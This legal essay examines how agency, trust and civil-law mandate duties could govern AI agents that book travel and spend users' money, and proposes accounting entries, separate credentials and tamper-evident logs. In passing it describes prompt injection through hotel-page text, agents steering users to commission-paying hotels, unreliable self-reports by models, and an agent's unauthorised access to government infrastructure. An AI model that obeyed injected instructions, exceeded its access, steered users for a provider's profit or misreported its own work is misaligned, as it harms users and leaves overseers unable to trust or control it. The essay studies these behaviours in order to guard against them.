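Somebody still has to turn "a nice week, nothing extravagant" into limits a computer can enforce. South and colleagues propose that a model draft the rules and the user review them. They acknowledge that she may miss errors, that an attacker could trick the model into drafting rules that are too generous, and that rules go out of date as the task changes. Cryptography can stop a subagent from widening the permission it received, but it can't show that the permission was right. The services also have to enforce the limits honestly. The hotel can't tell from a token with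 a $2,000 limit how much the airline has already charged, so the scheme would need something like the reservation step in *Provable Authority* to prevent the $8,000 problem.

Tomašev and colleagues' framework is broader and further from a working product. Agents would bid for tasks, build up reputations, and put down deposits that they could lose if their work failed a check. Liability would pass up the chain, so if agent A delegated to B and B to C, the user would claim against A, A against B, and B against C. Long chains would have "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the user for new authority.

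Accepting responsibility writes the agency rule into a contract, but software has no money, so a company would have to back the promise and the deposit. Asking the user for approval moves towards co-agency, because if she agrees, the provider can argue that she appointed the next agent herself. That seems fair if she knows which agent it is and what it will do, but much less fair if she clicked through a pop-up without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a delegation chain merely to absorb liability.

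One proposal would split a task until someone can check each part. This works better for computer code than for choosing a pleasant hotel, so the proposal uses arbitration for subjective work. Cryptographic proofs add delay and computing costs, which could leave users with less money relying on unchecked work. Neither this proposal nor one based on tokens and logs would detect most disloyalty, because an agent with a valid token and a perfect log can still pick the hotel that pays its provider.

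### Copies of one model

When a provider runs several copies of its own model, a court applying the trust rule would have little to examine. It would ask whether the provider selected, instructed and reviewed the Lisbon subagents with care, but the provider had no rival candidates to compare, and the parent, another copy, wrote the instructions and reviewed the results. If the provider passed the test anyway, the user's only claim would be against a program that has no money and belongs to the provider. The trust rule can release a careful trustee because it gives the trust a claim against somebody else, which the user would not have here.

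The trust rule would also let a provider escape liability by rearranging its software. Suppose a single program books the wrong week, and the provider owes the user the $600 she lost. The provider then redesigns the product so that the program always starts a copy to make the booking, and the copy makes the same mistake. Under the trust rule, the provider might now owe nothing.

The agency rule fits better. Cheong and colleagues reject the usual test for employers' liability but keep the idea behind it, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. For copies of one model, this is usually the provider, which can correct a fault in all of them. The user would only need to find out that one of the copies made the mistake, not which one.

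The user would still have to show that a copy's conduct fell short of the required standard. If a carefully chosen hotel floods, the provider owes her nothing. The Washington case *Meek v. Behrens* (1927) set a much harsher rule, under which a trustee who delegated became a "guarantor" against any loss, whether or not the delegation had caused it.

The choice of subagent still matters when the provider can use different models, for example a smaller one to save money. Under the trust rule, a court would have to decide whether the smaller model was a prudent choice for the task. The agency rule makes the provider responsible for that model's mistakes even if the choice was prudent.

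The agency rule also seems right when the provider brings in an outside specialist, such as the visa company, although the case for the trust rule is stronger here. Modern trust law encourages trustees to use experts, and a provider that had to answer for every expert might do the visa work with its own copies and do it worse. But the user did not choose the visa company, may not know its name, and is unlikely to sue it over a lost $300 fee, while the provider deals with the company regularly and can claim the money back. The exception is when the user picked the company herself and knew what it would do, because the company is then her co-agent.

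## Accounts, records and separate property

The user whose $300 visa fee went missing can claim it back only if she learns that her agent paid it, to whom and why. The duty to account entitles her to that information. It is one of the oldest fiduciary rules, and medieval English law already required guardians and manorial bailiffs to account for the rents they collected.

Section 8.12 of the Restatement of Agency sets out three duties, which the agent and principal can vary by agreement:

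1. The agent must not deal with the principal's property so that it looks like his own.
2. He must not mix her property with anyone else's.
3. He must keep accounts of the money and property he receives or pays out for her, and give them to her.

The son selling his mother's house should therefore pay the buyer's deposit into an account in her name, keep the photographer's invoice and show her the figures. If he acts under a power of attorney, a statute may state these duties explicitly. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 18-C, §5-914. Agent's Duties* requires an agent to record every receipt, payment and transaction he makes for the principal. Florida's statute, which the Florida Senate publishes, requires the same records and also an inventory each time he opens her safe-deposit box.

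According to the trade association Oregon Realtors, estate agents seldom have trouble with this duty because the only client money they usually hold is the buyer's deposit. An AI agent, however, may have access to a bank card, a dozen logins and years of email.

Trustees have stricter versions of these duties. Section 810 of the Uniform Trust Code requires a trustee to keep adequate records and to hold trust property apart from his own. Where feasible, he must also have the trust's ownership shown in records kept by an outsider, such as a bank. He may invest the money of several trusts together if his records show each one's share. Under section 813 he must report at least once a year to the beneficiaries who can currently receive payments. The report covers the trust's property, debts, receipts and payments, and the amount and source of his pay. The section also requires him to volunteer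 material facts, much as an agent must.

### The fiduciary has to justify the figures

Someone who sues for damages normally has to prove her loss. In an accounting, once the mother shows that her son received her money, he has to show where it went. Suppose his account lists $2,400 for roof repairs and he has no invoice. Unless he can support the payment in some other way, the court strikes it out and he owes her $2,400, even if she can't prove that he kept the money. If he left out $500 that a neighbour paid to rent the garage, she can have the court add it.

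Courts also resolve doubts against the person who caused them. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them, so the judge told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the setting. The goldsmith was not a fiduciary, but courts reason similarly about a trustee whose bad records make the truth impossible to find.

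*Re Hallett's Estate* (1880) applies this attitude to mixed money. Hallett, an English solicitor, sold bonds he held for a client, paid the proceeds into his own bank account and kept spending from it. He died without enough to pay everyone. The usual rule for bank accounts treated the first money in as the first money out, which would have used up part of the client's money. The Court of Appeal instead presumed that a fiduciary spends his own money first, because that is the only money he may lawfully spend.

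Suppose the son has $10,000 in his account and adds the $30,000 deposit on his mother's house.

| What happens next | Balance | Amount she can claim as her own property |
|---|---|---|
| He spends $10,000 on a holiday | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| He gambles away $18,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| His employer pays him $20,000 | $32,000 | $12,000 |

She receives what she can claim as property ahead of his creditors. For the other $18,000 she is one creditor among many. Wages he later deposits do not restore her share, because later cases limit it to the lowest balance the account reached after the mixing. The son also cannot use the presumption to his advantage. If he had first bought shares with $10,000 from the account and then gambled away the rest, *Re Oatway* (1903) would let her claim the shares.

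An AI provider could face the same rule if it held money for its users. Suppose 10,000 users each prepay $50, and the provider puts the $500,000 into an ordinary account with $200,000 of its own. It spends $300,000 from the account on advertising and then fails. Under Hallett's presumption, the remaining $400,000 belongs to the users, or $40 each if they share equally. If the provider had kept their money in a separate account, each user would have had the full $50. Users would lose this protection if the terms of service made the $50 a purchase of credit, because the money would then belong to the provider.

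### What an entry should contain

Many of an AI agent's acts, such as sending an email or sharing a passport number, cost nothing and would never appear in a financial account. An AI agent's account should therefore have an entry for every act that affects the user's money, information or dealings with other people. A hotel booking for the Lisbon trip might look like this:

| Field | Example | Where the fact should come from |
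|---|---|---|
| Action | Five nights at the Linden, refundable until 1 May | The hotel's confirmation |
| Authority relied on | The user's request of 2 April, with an $800 limit for hotels | The stored request and limit |
| Cost | $760 on her card | The card issuer |
| Counterparty | The company that runs the hotel, and the website that took the booking | The confirmation and the card issuer |
| Source of any instruction | The user; text on the hotel's page told the agent to add a spa day, and it did not | Software outside the model that labels incoming text |
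| Commission earned | $76 from the hotel, credited to the user | The provider's own financial records |

The authority field needs more than the words "user approved". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, warns in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" by reflex. The entry should therefore preserve what the screen showed the user when she clicked.

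The source field should record a verified account, because anyone can fake a display name. The commission figure has to come from the provider's financial records, because the commission never passes through the user's card and the agent may not know about it.

Few users would read 200 entries a night, so the provider should group the routine ones and list anything unusual separately. It should still number every entry and let the user open any of them. If 10 of the 200 entries are false and the user checks 20 at random, they have about a 66% chance of finding at least one false entry.

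### Why a log or a summary is not enough

A raw log lists events in the order the software produced them. One booking can fill hundreds of lines with page loads, retries and error codes, and a refund three weeks later will appear far from the booking in the log. The user could not easily tell from it whether the agent stayed within her spending limit.

The agent's own summary is much easier to read, but a model's reports on its own work are not reliable. Similarly, a trustee does not fulfill the duty to account by giving the court a well-written letter instead of receipts.

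Ordinary software can build an account from the log without asking the model what happened. It attaches a receipt or confirmation to each entry and compares the totals with records that someone else keeps. Suppose the user puts $2,000 on a prepaid card for Lisbon. The account shows $880 for flights, $760 for the hotel, $90 for museums and $60 for restaurant deposits, and later a museum refund of $45. The card should then hold

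2,000 − (880 + 760 + 90 + 60) + 45 = $255.

If the card issuer shows $213 in charges, the provider has to explain the $42 missing from its own records or refund it. For acts that cost nothing, the provider can check its records against other outside records, such as the email service's list of the user's sent messages.

The provider should also make it hard for anyone to change the account afterwards. A common method gives each entry a fingerprint,

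hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint before it, and H is a function that turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does. If someone edits entry 12, every fingerprint from the twelfth onwards will be different, and a user who saved the latest one can detect the change. The method does nothing about an entry that was false when the provider made it.

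### Separate credentials, memory and data

The comparison with the user's sent messages fails if the agent writes from the user's login, because nobody can tell her emails from the agent's. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent using its user's credentials looks to a bank or shop like the user herself. The bank cannot refuse requests that go beyond what she allowed, and a court later has no record linking a harmful act to the responsible company. The first duty in section 8.12 addresses the opposite confusion, in which the principal's property looks to outsiders like the agent's.

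NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that runs it. It prefers short-lived credentials with narrow permissions over the long-lived keys many developers use, which work for anyone who obtains them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* reports that Amazon stopped Meta's agent, Muse, from buying on its site, complaining that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. This may keep passwords safe, but it does not let Amazon distinguish a customer's purchase from a program's. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each web request, which is easy to fake.

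Payment methods should be separate too, for example with a different card number and limit for each user. The agent's memory should be separate as well, because a fact learned from one user could otherwise turn up in its work for another. Someone who uses the same agent at home and at work is acting for two principals, herself and her employer, and the agent should keep a separate memory for each. Separation also makes misuse easier to see. Section 8.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency forbids an agent to use the principal's property for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. A provider that used one subscriber's newspaper login to answer other users' questions would breach that duty even if the subscriber paid nothing extra.

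Mixing does more lasting damage to information than to money. Dollars are interchangeable, so a court can decide that $12,000 of the son's balance is his mother's and give it back. It cannot take back a diagnosis that has entered a shared memory and reached a stranger. If a provider trains a model on its users' messages, it may have no practical way to remove one user's messages afterwards. Keeping data separate from the start therefore has to provide the protection that Hallett's presumption provides for money.

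### If the log is missing

A court could presume that an act was unauthorised if the provider has no record of it, so a provider without a record of a disputed booking could lose more than its commission. Suppose 1,000 users complain that an agent steered them to a worse hotel, and it steered only 100 of them, at a cost of $25 each. A provider with good records pays $2,500. A provider that deleted its records probably pays nothing if the users have to prove the steering, but under the presumption it pays all 1,000, or $25,000.

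This rule would be harsh on an honest provider whose storage failed. The court could soften it by letting the provider rely on other evidence, such as the hotel's records, but should resolve any remaining doubt against the provider.

The greater drawback is the loss of privacy, because a provider that loses a dispute whenever a record is missing will want to keep everything. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to several parts of a user's life can infer illnesses, money troubles or immigration status from unrelated tasks, and a complete log would keep the evidence in one place. It would also hold messages from friends who never agreed to be recorded. NIST notes that logs often contain unprotected keys, so a thief who copied one might get into the user's accounts. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want users to have a legal right to delete their personal information,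 which a provider might resist by saying it needs the records to defend itself.

The presumption could instead apply only to the six fields in the table, so that the provider could keep the emails and documents the agent read for a much shorter time. To rerun a hotel choice, an auditor mainly needs the request and the hotels and prices the agent saw, which are far less private than an inbox. The provider could also give the user a signed copy of each entry and then delete its own. If the user asked for the deletion after a clear warning, she could not use the missing record against the provider.

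Trust law also limits how long a beneficiary has to sue. Under section 1005 of the Uniform Trust Code, she has one year after receiving a report that adequately discloses a possible claim and tells her about the deadline. A similar rule for AI agents would reward providers for sending clear accounts, since they could safely delete the underlying records a year later. The notice would have to be prominent, because the rule would be unfair to a user whose report arrived among many other notifications.

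### Standards in late 2026

No standard yet specifies an account like this, but NIST is working on parts of it. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity.

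The same month, in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and OpenID Connect, to AI agents. They asked how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent, and how to tie each action to a human's authorisation. They also proposed tracking where prompts and data come from, which would supply the source field in the table. They focused on agents that companies run internally and left those that individuals use for later.

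The centre received about 650 responses and has since decided to cover consumers too, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten principles with three co-authors. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they include a distinct identity for each agent, minimal and temporary access, and a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and plans a practice guide with worked examples. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now have to write in place of "AI".)

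Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview tool from Amazon's cloud business that lets customers trace actions to individual agents, even when the agents share one set of permissions. It also describes Web Bot Auth, a protocol in development that lets websites verify the company behind an agent, but not whether the user authorised a particular purchase.

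Most of this work would help to establish who acted and with what permission. The concept paper's logging plans cover actions, data and outcomes but do not mention what the provider earned, so the logs would not show commissions. NIST's principle protects the record from the agent, but a user may need protection from the provider that stores it. The AI AGENT Act would require records to be kept, but users would still have to rely on the provider if it holds them.

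Governments have the same problem. McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that they need their own records. This view suits a vendor, but a good example supports it. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The agency did not know until OpenAI told it in September.

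## Mandate and good faith in civil-law countries

Most of continental Europe and Latin America, and much of East Asia, belong to the civil-law tradition, in which lawyers start from a comprehensive code. Few of these countries have a general doctrine of fiduciary duty, but they reach many of the same results through mandate, a contract under which one person undertakes to act for another, and good faith, which applies to every contract. A user in Munich or Lyon who wanted an account of her AI agent's spending would rely on these rules rather than on the Restatement or English cases.

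*Fiduciary Principles in European Civil Law Systems* (Gelter and Helleringer, 2018) explains why English law needed a separate category for fiduciary duties. A common-law contract requires each side to give something in return, so a son who sells his mother's house as a favour has no contract with her. Courts of equity, which were separate from the ordinary courts, developed fiduciary duties to cover people like him. Continental countries never had separate courts of equity, and their contracts can be unpaid, so the son's promise to his mother is a contract.

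### The German rules on mandate

Sections 662 to 674 of the German Civil Code set out the duties of the "mandatary", who does the work, towards the "mandator", who asked for it. Section 662 covers only unpaid work, but section 675 applies most of the rules to paid services that involve managing someone else's affairs, which could include a subscription to an AI travel agent.

| Section | Duty | What it could mean for the provider of an AI travel agent |
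|---|---|---|
| 663 | Anyone who publicly offers a service must refuse a task promptly | If the agent cannot book ferries, it tells the user at once |
| 664 | In case of doubt, do not transfer the task to a third party | It does not pass the trip to another company without permission |
| 666 | Report as necessary, answer questions about progress and account at the end | The user can ask at any time what it has booked |
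| 667 | Hand over everything received for the task or obtained by doing it | Refunds, unspent money and probably commissions go to the user |
| 668 | Pay interest on the mandator's money used for oneself | It cannot borrow prepaid balances free of charge |
| 671 | Withdraw only in a way that lets the mandator make other arrangements | It does not shut down halfway through a booking without a compelling reason |

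Section 664 combines the two approaches to delegation that American law divides between trusts and agency. If the mandator allows a transfer, the mandatary is liable only for fault in making it, such as choosing a bad replacement. If he keeps the task and uses an assistant, he is liable for the assistant's fault. Copies of a provider's own model resemble assistants, so the provider would be liable for their mistakes. However, section 675 does not extend section 664 to paid services, so a paying user would have to find the same protection in her contract or elsewhere in the code.

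Under section 672 of the German Civil Code, a mandate survives the mandator's death in case of doubt, so a software agent that renews subscriptions might keep renewing them until the mandator's heirs cancel.

Under section 675, someone who merely gives advice does not have to compensate a person who loses money by following it, unless a contract, a tort or another statute makes the adviser liable. A free chatbot that recommends a hotel may therefore owe the user much less than an agent that undertakes to book one.

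German law also separates the agent's power to bind the principal from his duties to her, which Gelter and Helleringer describe as the difference between what an agent can do and what he may do. The effect is much like that of apparent authority in American law. If an AI system books a hotel room above its user's private price limit, the user may owe the hotel for the room, but the system's provider is responsible to her for exceeding the limit.

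### Self-dealing in Germany and France

Section 181 of the German code bars an agent from making a contract between his principal and himself, or between his principal and someone else he represents. The rule exempts deals the principal has permitted and those that only carry out an existing obligation. For example, an AI agent could pay the monthly fee its user already owes its provider, but could not sign her up for the provider's insurance unless she had allowed it.

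An auditor could check much of this by looking at who acted for each side. But if a hotel accepts its own bookings and pays the provider a commission, the provider has acted only for the user, and section 181 does not apply on its wording. The same is true if the provider owns the hotel through a separate company. The user would have to claim the commission under section 667.

France has a similar rule in article 1161 of its Civil Code, translated by Cartwright, Fauvarque-Cosson and Whittaker in *The Law of Contract, the General Regime of Obligations*. A representative may not act for both parties to a contract if their interests conflict, and may not contract on his own behalf with the person he represents. The contract is void unless legislation permits it or the person represented authorises or ratifies it. Since 2018 the article has protected only natural persons, so a small company that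 used an AI agent could not invoke it.

Article 1157 also lets a principal have a contract annulled if her representative abused his authority to her detriment in making it, and the other party knew of the abuse or could not have been unaware of it. A hotel that pays an AI provider to favor it, and knows that the provider hides this from users, might lose the booking as well as the commission it paid.

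Article 1158 lets a third party check an agent's authority. A hotel that doubts whether an AI agent may book a €900 suite can write to the user and set a reasonable deadline for confirmation. If she does not answer in time, the law treats the agent as authorised, as long as the letter warned her of this. That would suit a user who reads her messages but could be expensive for one who ignores most notifications.

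### The French rules on mandate

Articles 1984 to 2010 of the French Civil Code cover the mandate. A French mandate is mainly a way to make contracts and perform other legal acts through someone else, as a course from the online law school UNJF explains. It therefore suits an AI agent that books hotels better than it suits one that only compares them.

Article 1992 of the French Civil Code makes a mandatary liable for faults as well as fraud, but courts apply this less strictly if he works for free, according to the translation in *Obligations of the agent* on the law firm site French Business Law. A provider might argue that its free AI agent deserves this leniency, and the user could reply that an agent earning commissions on her bookings is hardly free. The provider's argument would be weak in Germany, where even an unpaid mandatary is liable for ordinary negligence, which courts judge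 by an objective standard.

Article 1993 requires the mandatary to account to the principal for everything he received by virtue of his authority, "even if what he would have received had not been due to the principal", as translated in French Business Law's *Article 1993 of the French Civil Code*. If an airline mistakenly refunds €240 instead of €200, the agent must pass all €240 on to the user, and any dispute over the extra €40 is between the user and the airline.

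French law also limits how far a provider can reduce its duties in its terms of service. Good faith is a matter of public policy under article 1104, so parties cannot contract out of it. Under article 1170, a clause has no effect if it deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance. A provider that advertised an agent to act for its users, but stated in its terms that it acted for nobody, could have difficulty enforcing that statement. In the American case about Priceline's hotel bids, a court accepted that the company was not its customers' agent. A French user would still have to show that the provider had promised to act for her.

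### The European model rules and Japan

*Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (von Bar, Clive and colleagues) sets out the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that no legislature has enacted. Under Book IV.D, on mandates, the agent must act in the principal's interests as far as he knows or should know them, and must ask if he does not know enough. He generally may not become the other party to the contract he was hired to arrange. If the principal is a consumer, the agent may do so only if she expressly consents for that particular contract or her instructions were so precise that her interests are not at risk.

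This is stricter than the American rule, which lets a principal consent in advance to a type of transaction. Under the stricter rule, a user who ticked a box permitting purchases "from our affiliates" would not have authorized the provider to sell her its own luggage.

Japan's Civil Code also provides for mandate and requires the mandatary to use the care of a good manager. Company directors are mandataries of the company, and a separate provision requires them to act loyally. After Yawata Steel gave ¥3.5 million to the governing Liberal Democratic Party, a shareholder sued the directors responsible. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Japan ruled for the directors and held that the duty of loyalty only spelled out the duty of care more clearly. Some Japanese scholars disagree and treat loyalty as a separate, stricter duty.

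If disloyalty is a kind of carelessness, the company would normally have to prove a loss. Japan's Companies Act now makes this easier when a director competes with the company without approval, because it presumes that the company lost as much as the director gained.

### Does civil law have fiduciary loyalty?

Good faith applies between people on opposite sides of a deal. It requires each party to respect the other's interests while pursuing its own, whereas fiduciary loyalty requires a party to put its own interests aside. The Draft Common Frame of Reference, in the text reproduced by Trans-Lex, describes good faith as "honesty, openness and consideration for the interests of the other party". A hotel acting in good faith would tell a guest that its pool is closed, but it could still charge as much as she was willing to pay. If her agent owed her fiduciary loyalty, he could not seek any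 gain of his own from the booking without her consent.

Gelter and Helleringer argue that civil law contains something like fiduciary loyalty, at the far end of a scale that begins with ordinary good faith. They cite a case in which a French bank waited six years to enforce a clause that let it terminate a loan. By then the borrower had repaid the capital, but the bank claimed penalties for delay, and the court refused them. A party may use a right to terminate only in the circumstances for which the other party granted it, which is close to the English rule against improper purposes.

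German scholars disagree about how the duty of loyalty relates to good faith. Joachim Hennrichs traces the loyalty of directors and shareholders to section 242, the code's good-faith provision, and sees it as a more demanding version of the same duty because these people have power over others' interests. Marcus Lutter and Stefan Grundmann think it is different in kind. In an ordinary sale, regard for the other party's interests is incidental to delivering the goods, but for someone who manages another person's affairs it is the main obligation.

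Other evidence suggests that civil-law loyalty is weaker than the common-law version. Gelter and Helleringer themselves find that the duties French courts derive from good faith are light and do not include a duty to account. France has relied more on specific prohibitions than on a general principle of loyalty. Even Liechtenstein, which adopted the trust in 1926, lets a trustee deal with the trust in the usual course of business unless the trust deed forbids it.

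The dispute matters most when a provider profits in a way that no article mentions, such as selling advertisers access to users at the moment they ask for advice. A German court that accepted a general principle of loyalty could apply it to the new practice. A French court might have to choose between interpreting an existing article broadly and applying the milder duty of good faith. Legislators can close such gaps. Binder describes how European Union rules for securities firms, which clearly came from common-law fiduciary principles, now bind firms in every member state. Legislators could adopt a similar rule for AI providers without settling whether civil law already has a duty of loyalty.

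### A cancelled flight

Section 665 of the German Civil Code suits AI agents better than almost any other rule on mandate. A mandatary may depart from his instructions if he is entitled to assume that the mandator would approve if she knew the facts. He must first notify her and wait for her decision, "unless postponement entails danger".

Suppose a user tells her AI agent to book her on the 18:00 direct flight to Madrid on Monday, which costs €180. She is giving a talk in Madrid at 09:00 on Tuesday for a fee of €800. At 14:00 on Monday the airline cancels the flight and refunds the fare. The only other flight that would get her there in time leaves at 20:30 and costs €260. The agent could apply the rule as follows.

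1. **Is this a departure from the instruction?** Yes. She named a flight, and this is a different one at a higher price.
2. **Would she approve if she knew?** Probably. Her calendar shows the talk, and €80 more is a small price for keeping an €800 fee. If she were only visiting a friend, the agent should be much less sure.
3. **Has the agent told her?** It sends her the facts, the price and what it intends to do if she does not reply.
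4. **Would it be dangerous to wait?** This depends on how quickly the seats are selling and how soon she is likely to answer.

Suppose there is a 15% chance each hour that the last seats will go, which would cost her €800, and a 10% chance that she would rather stay at home and waste the €260 ticket. Buying without her answer costs her €26 on average. Waiting costs her an average of €120 an hour, or €2 a minute, so the two costs are equal after about 13 minutes. If she usually replies within five minutes, the agent should wait. If she is on another flight for the next three hours, it should buy the ticket and report what it has done.

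The code contains no such formula, and a court would decide what counts as danger. If the agent was entitled to buy the ticket, the user would have to pay the extra €80, because section 670 requires her to reimburse expenses the agent could reasonably consider necessary. Otherwise the provider might have to pay it.

The Swiss rule is stricter than the German one. Under Article 397 of the Code of Obligations (*Obligationenrecht*), as translated at droit-bilingue.ch, a mandatary may depart from the principal's instructions only if circumstances prevent him from getting her permission and he may safely assume that she would have given it. If the user is in a meeting but would answer a phone call, a Swiss agent would have to ring her, however fast the seats were selling. The German wording leaves more room to send her a message and buy the seats.

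The German code took effect in 1900, when notifying someone could mean sending a telegram. Software can send a message in a second, so an AI agent should notify its user even when an emergency leaves no time to wait for an answer.

Section 665 allows an agent to depart from instructions because of facts the principal did not know, but not because of a difference of opinion. The agent may act on the cancellation because she did not know about it when she gave the instruction. It could not book her on a train because its developer thinks people should fly less, since she already knew she could take a train.

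However, the danger exception is open to abuse. If the airline with the 20:30 flight pays the provider a commission, the provider gains whenever its agent decides that waiting is dangerous. The agent should therefore record how many seats were left and how quickly they were selling, using the airline's data rather than its own estimate.

AI agents could also create the danger themselves. If a storm cancels a flight with 180 passengers and most of them use AI agents, the remaining seats on other flights might go within a minute. Every agent could then truthfully claim that it had no time to ask, and the exception would become the usual case. An agent can avoid this by asking, when it makes the original booking, whether it may spend up to €300 to get the passenger there the same night if the flight is cancelled.

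### When the provider can keep the profit

A user who has lost nothing can recover money only if she has a right to the provider's profit, and civil-law countries are less consistent about this right than about the provider's duties to give accounts and follow instructions. Suppose a provider secretly earns a commission of €18 on each of 10,000 hotel bookings, or €180,000 in total. In 2,000 of those bookings, it steers the user to a hotel that is €5 worse for her, so users lose €10,000 in total.

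If the law only compensates losses, the provider could pay every user in full and still keep €170,000, whereas it would keep nothing if it had to hand over the commissions. In practice, few users will claim. If one in ten does, the provider pays about €1,000 under a loss-only rule and €18,000 under a surrender rule, and the scheme stays profitable either way. Surrender of profits deters much better than compensation, but it still needs a regulator or a collective claim to enforce it.

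German law can come close to the common-law result. Gelter and Helleringer read section 667 as requiring the agent to hand over all benefits received from the mandate, and the user does not have to prove a loss. France's article 1993 might also cover the commissions, although its reference to money not owed to the principal more naturally describes a mistaken payment like the airline's extra €40.

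Both provisions apply most clearly when the profit comes from the errand. A provider that uses what it learned while booking a user's hotel to sell advertising has not obviously obtained the advertising revenue "from carrying out" the booking. A German user might turn to section 687, reproduced in LawEuro's *Title 13. Agency without specific authorisation*. Under that section, someone who treats another person's business as his own, knowing that he is not entitled to, can owe her a mandatary's duties, including the duty to hand over what he obtained. She in turn owes him for what she gained from his work.

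The weak point of this remedy is its knowledge requirement. Boardman, the solicitor who honestly bought shares using information from his client's trust, would probably have escaped section 687, but the English court ordered him to give up his profit. An AI provider could say that nobody knew its system was using travel data to choose advertisements. A loss-only rule or a knowledge requirement therefore gives a provider a reason not to check what its software does.

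A user is worst off if her provider is not a mandatary at all, for instance because a court decides that it only rents her software. She may be entitled to damages for a breach of good faith, but she would have to prove that the provider's commissions caused her a loss, and the provider has no duty to account for them.

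## The duties written as rules that can be checked

Fiduciary law gives little help to a user whose provider is neither her legal agent nor her mandatary. A statute could still impose duties of loyalty and care on the provider, or the provider could promise them in a contract. Either way, the duties have to be precise enough for a regulator, court or tester to tell whether an AI agent kept them. In 2026 a US senator tried to write them this way in a bill, a legal technologist in a model contract with tests, and a computer scientist in a benchmark for negotiating agents.

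### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate's record of the bill (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) lists no other sponsor and shows that it went to the Commerce Committee. It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine described it.

The bill covers only software that a user authorises to deal with large online platforms, meaning those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. These platforms would have to admit the agents on the same terms as the user, and the agents would owe her duties.

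The wording discussed here comes from the June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) from Senator Mark Warner's office. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced bill lists the same duties except the limit on delegation. The bill's exact wording may have changed since the draft.

Under the draft, an agent may not act in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The clause applies only if the user is harmed, so an agent could keep a commission on a hotel that was also her best choice. The no-profit rule, which made Boardman hand over his gains, is stricter. The clause also mentions only benefits to the custodial user agent, which the draft defines as software. Commissions benefit the company behind the software, for which the draft has a separate term. A court would probably extend the clause to the company, but the drafters could easily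 have named it.

The agent also may not act in a way that will result in "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user". The draft makes no exception for a harm that brings a larger benefit, so read literally, the clause could stop an agent from paying a $50 exit fee to save its user $360 on her phone contract. The clause does not cover harm to outsiders, such as the restaurants with empty tables.

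The agent also must not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. In deciding what the user could reasonably expect, a court would ignore any terms of service that conflict with the duties. A provider that advertised a loyal shopping assistant therefore could not rely on a clause saying the assistant favours the provider's partners.

The remaining duties are these:

- **Data.** The agent may use her data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and never for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose.
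- **Care.** It must act as an ordinarily prudent person would in a like position. The draft does not expressly raise the standard for an agent that claims special skill, as the Restatement does.
- **Records.** It must record its actions in real time and show them to the user on request, apart from any she told it to delete. The draft does not require a record of what the provider earned.
- **Delegation.** It may pass her authority to another company's system only with her express, specific and revocable permission, and that system then owes the same duties. A provider's own copies of a model need no such permission.

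A user cannot waive any of this by contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent". Fiduciary law usually lets an informed principal consent to a conflict, and the Stanford brief would let a user consent to other uses of her data. Under Warner's draft, she could not accept targeted advertising in return for a free agent, even if she fully understood the trade.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, presents the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. But most of the draft's wording only forbids certain actions, so an agent that does nothing might breach only the duty of care.

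The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the duties and would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. The provider must take reasonable measures to keep its agents compliant, and it is liable for a "pattern or practice" of violations by those agents. If an agent steered one user in a thousand to a worse hotel, the provider could argue that there was no pattern.

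### A contract with forty-seven tests

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) avoids the question of whether an AI provider is a fiduciary by having the provider promise particular behaviour in a contract. The model contract lists duties to act, to be loyal, to take care, to obey and to disclose. A separate file lists the user's limits, which in Greenwood's tests included $200 per purchase, a short list of approved shops and no subscriptions that renew automatically. The contract also includes a rule from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that states have enacted. Under this rule, a person may be able to cancel a transaction if an automated system gave them no chance to correct a mistake.

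Greenwood gave these instructions to GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and sent it 47 requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. Seven simple programs checked the replies for particular features, and most of these programs mark a case "not applicable" if the issue they check for does not arise. A larger model, GPT-4o, then compared each reply with a description of what a loyal agent should have done.

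| Scorer | What it checks | Cases covered | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Commission did not sway the advice, and the agent disclosed it | 3 | 3 |
| Confirmation | The user had a chance to confirm or correct | 47 | 47 |
| Website terms | The agent respected a site's machine-readable rules | 4 | 4 |
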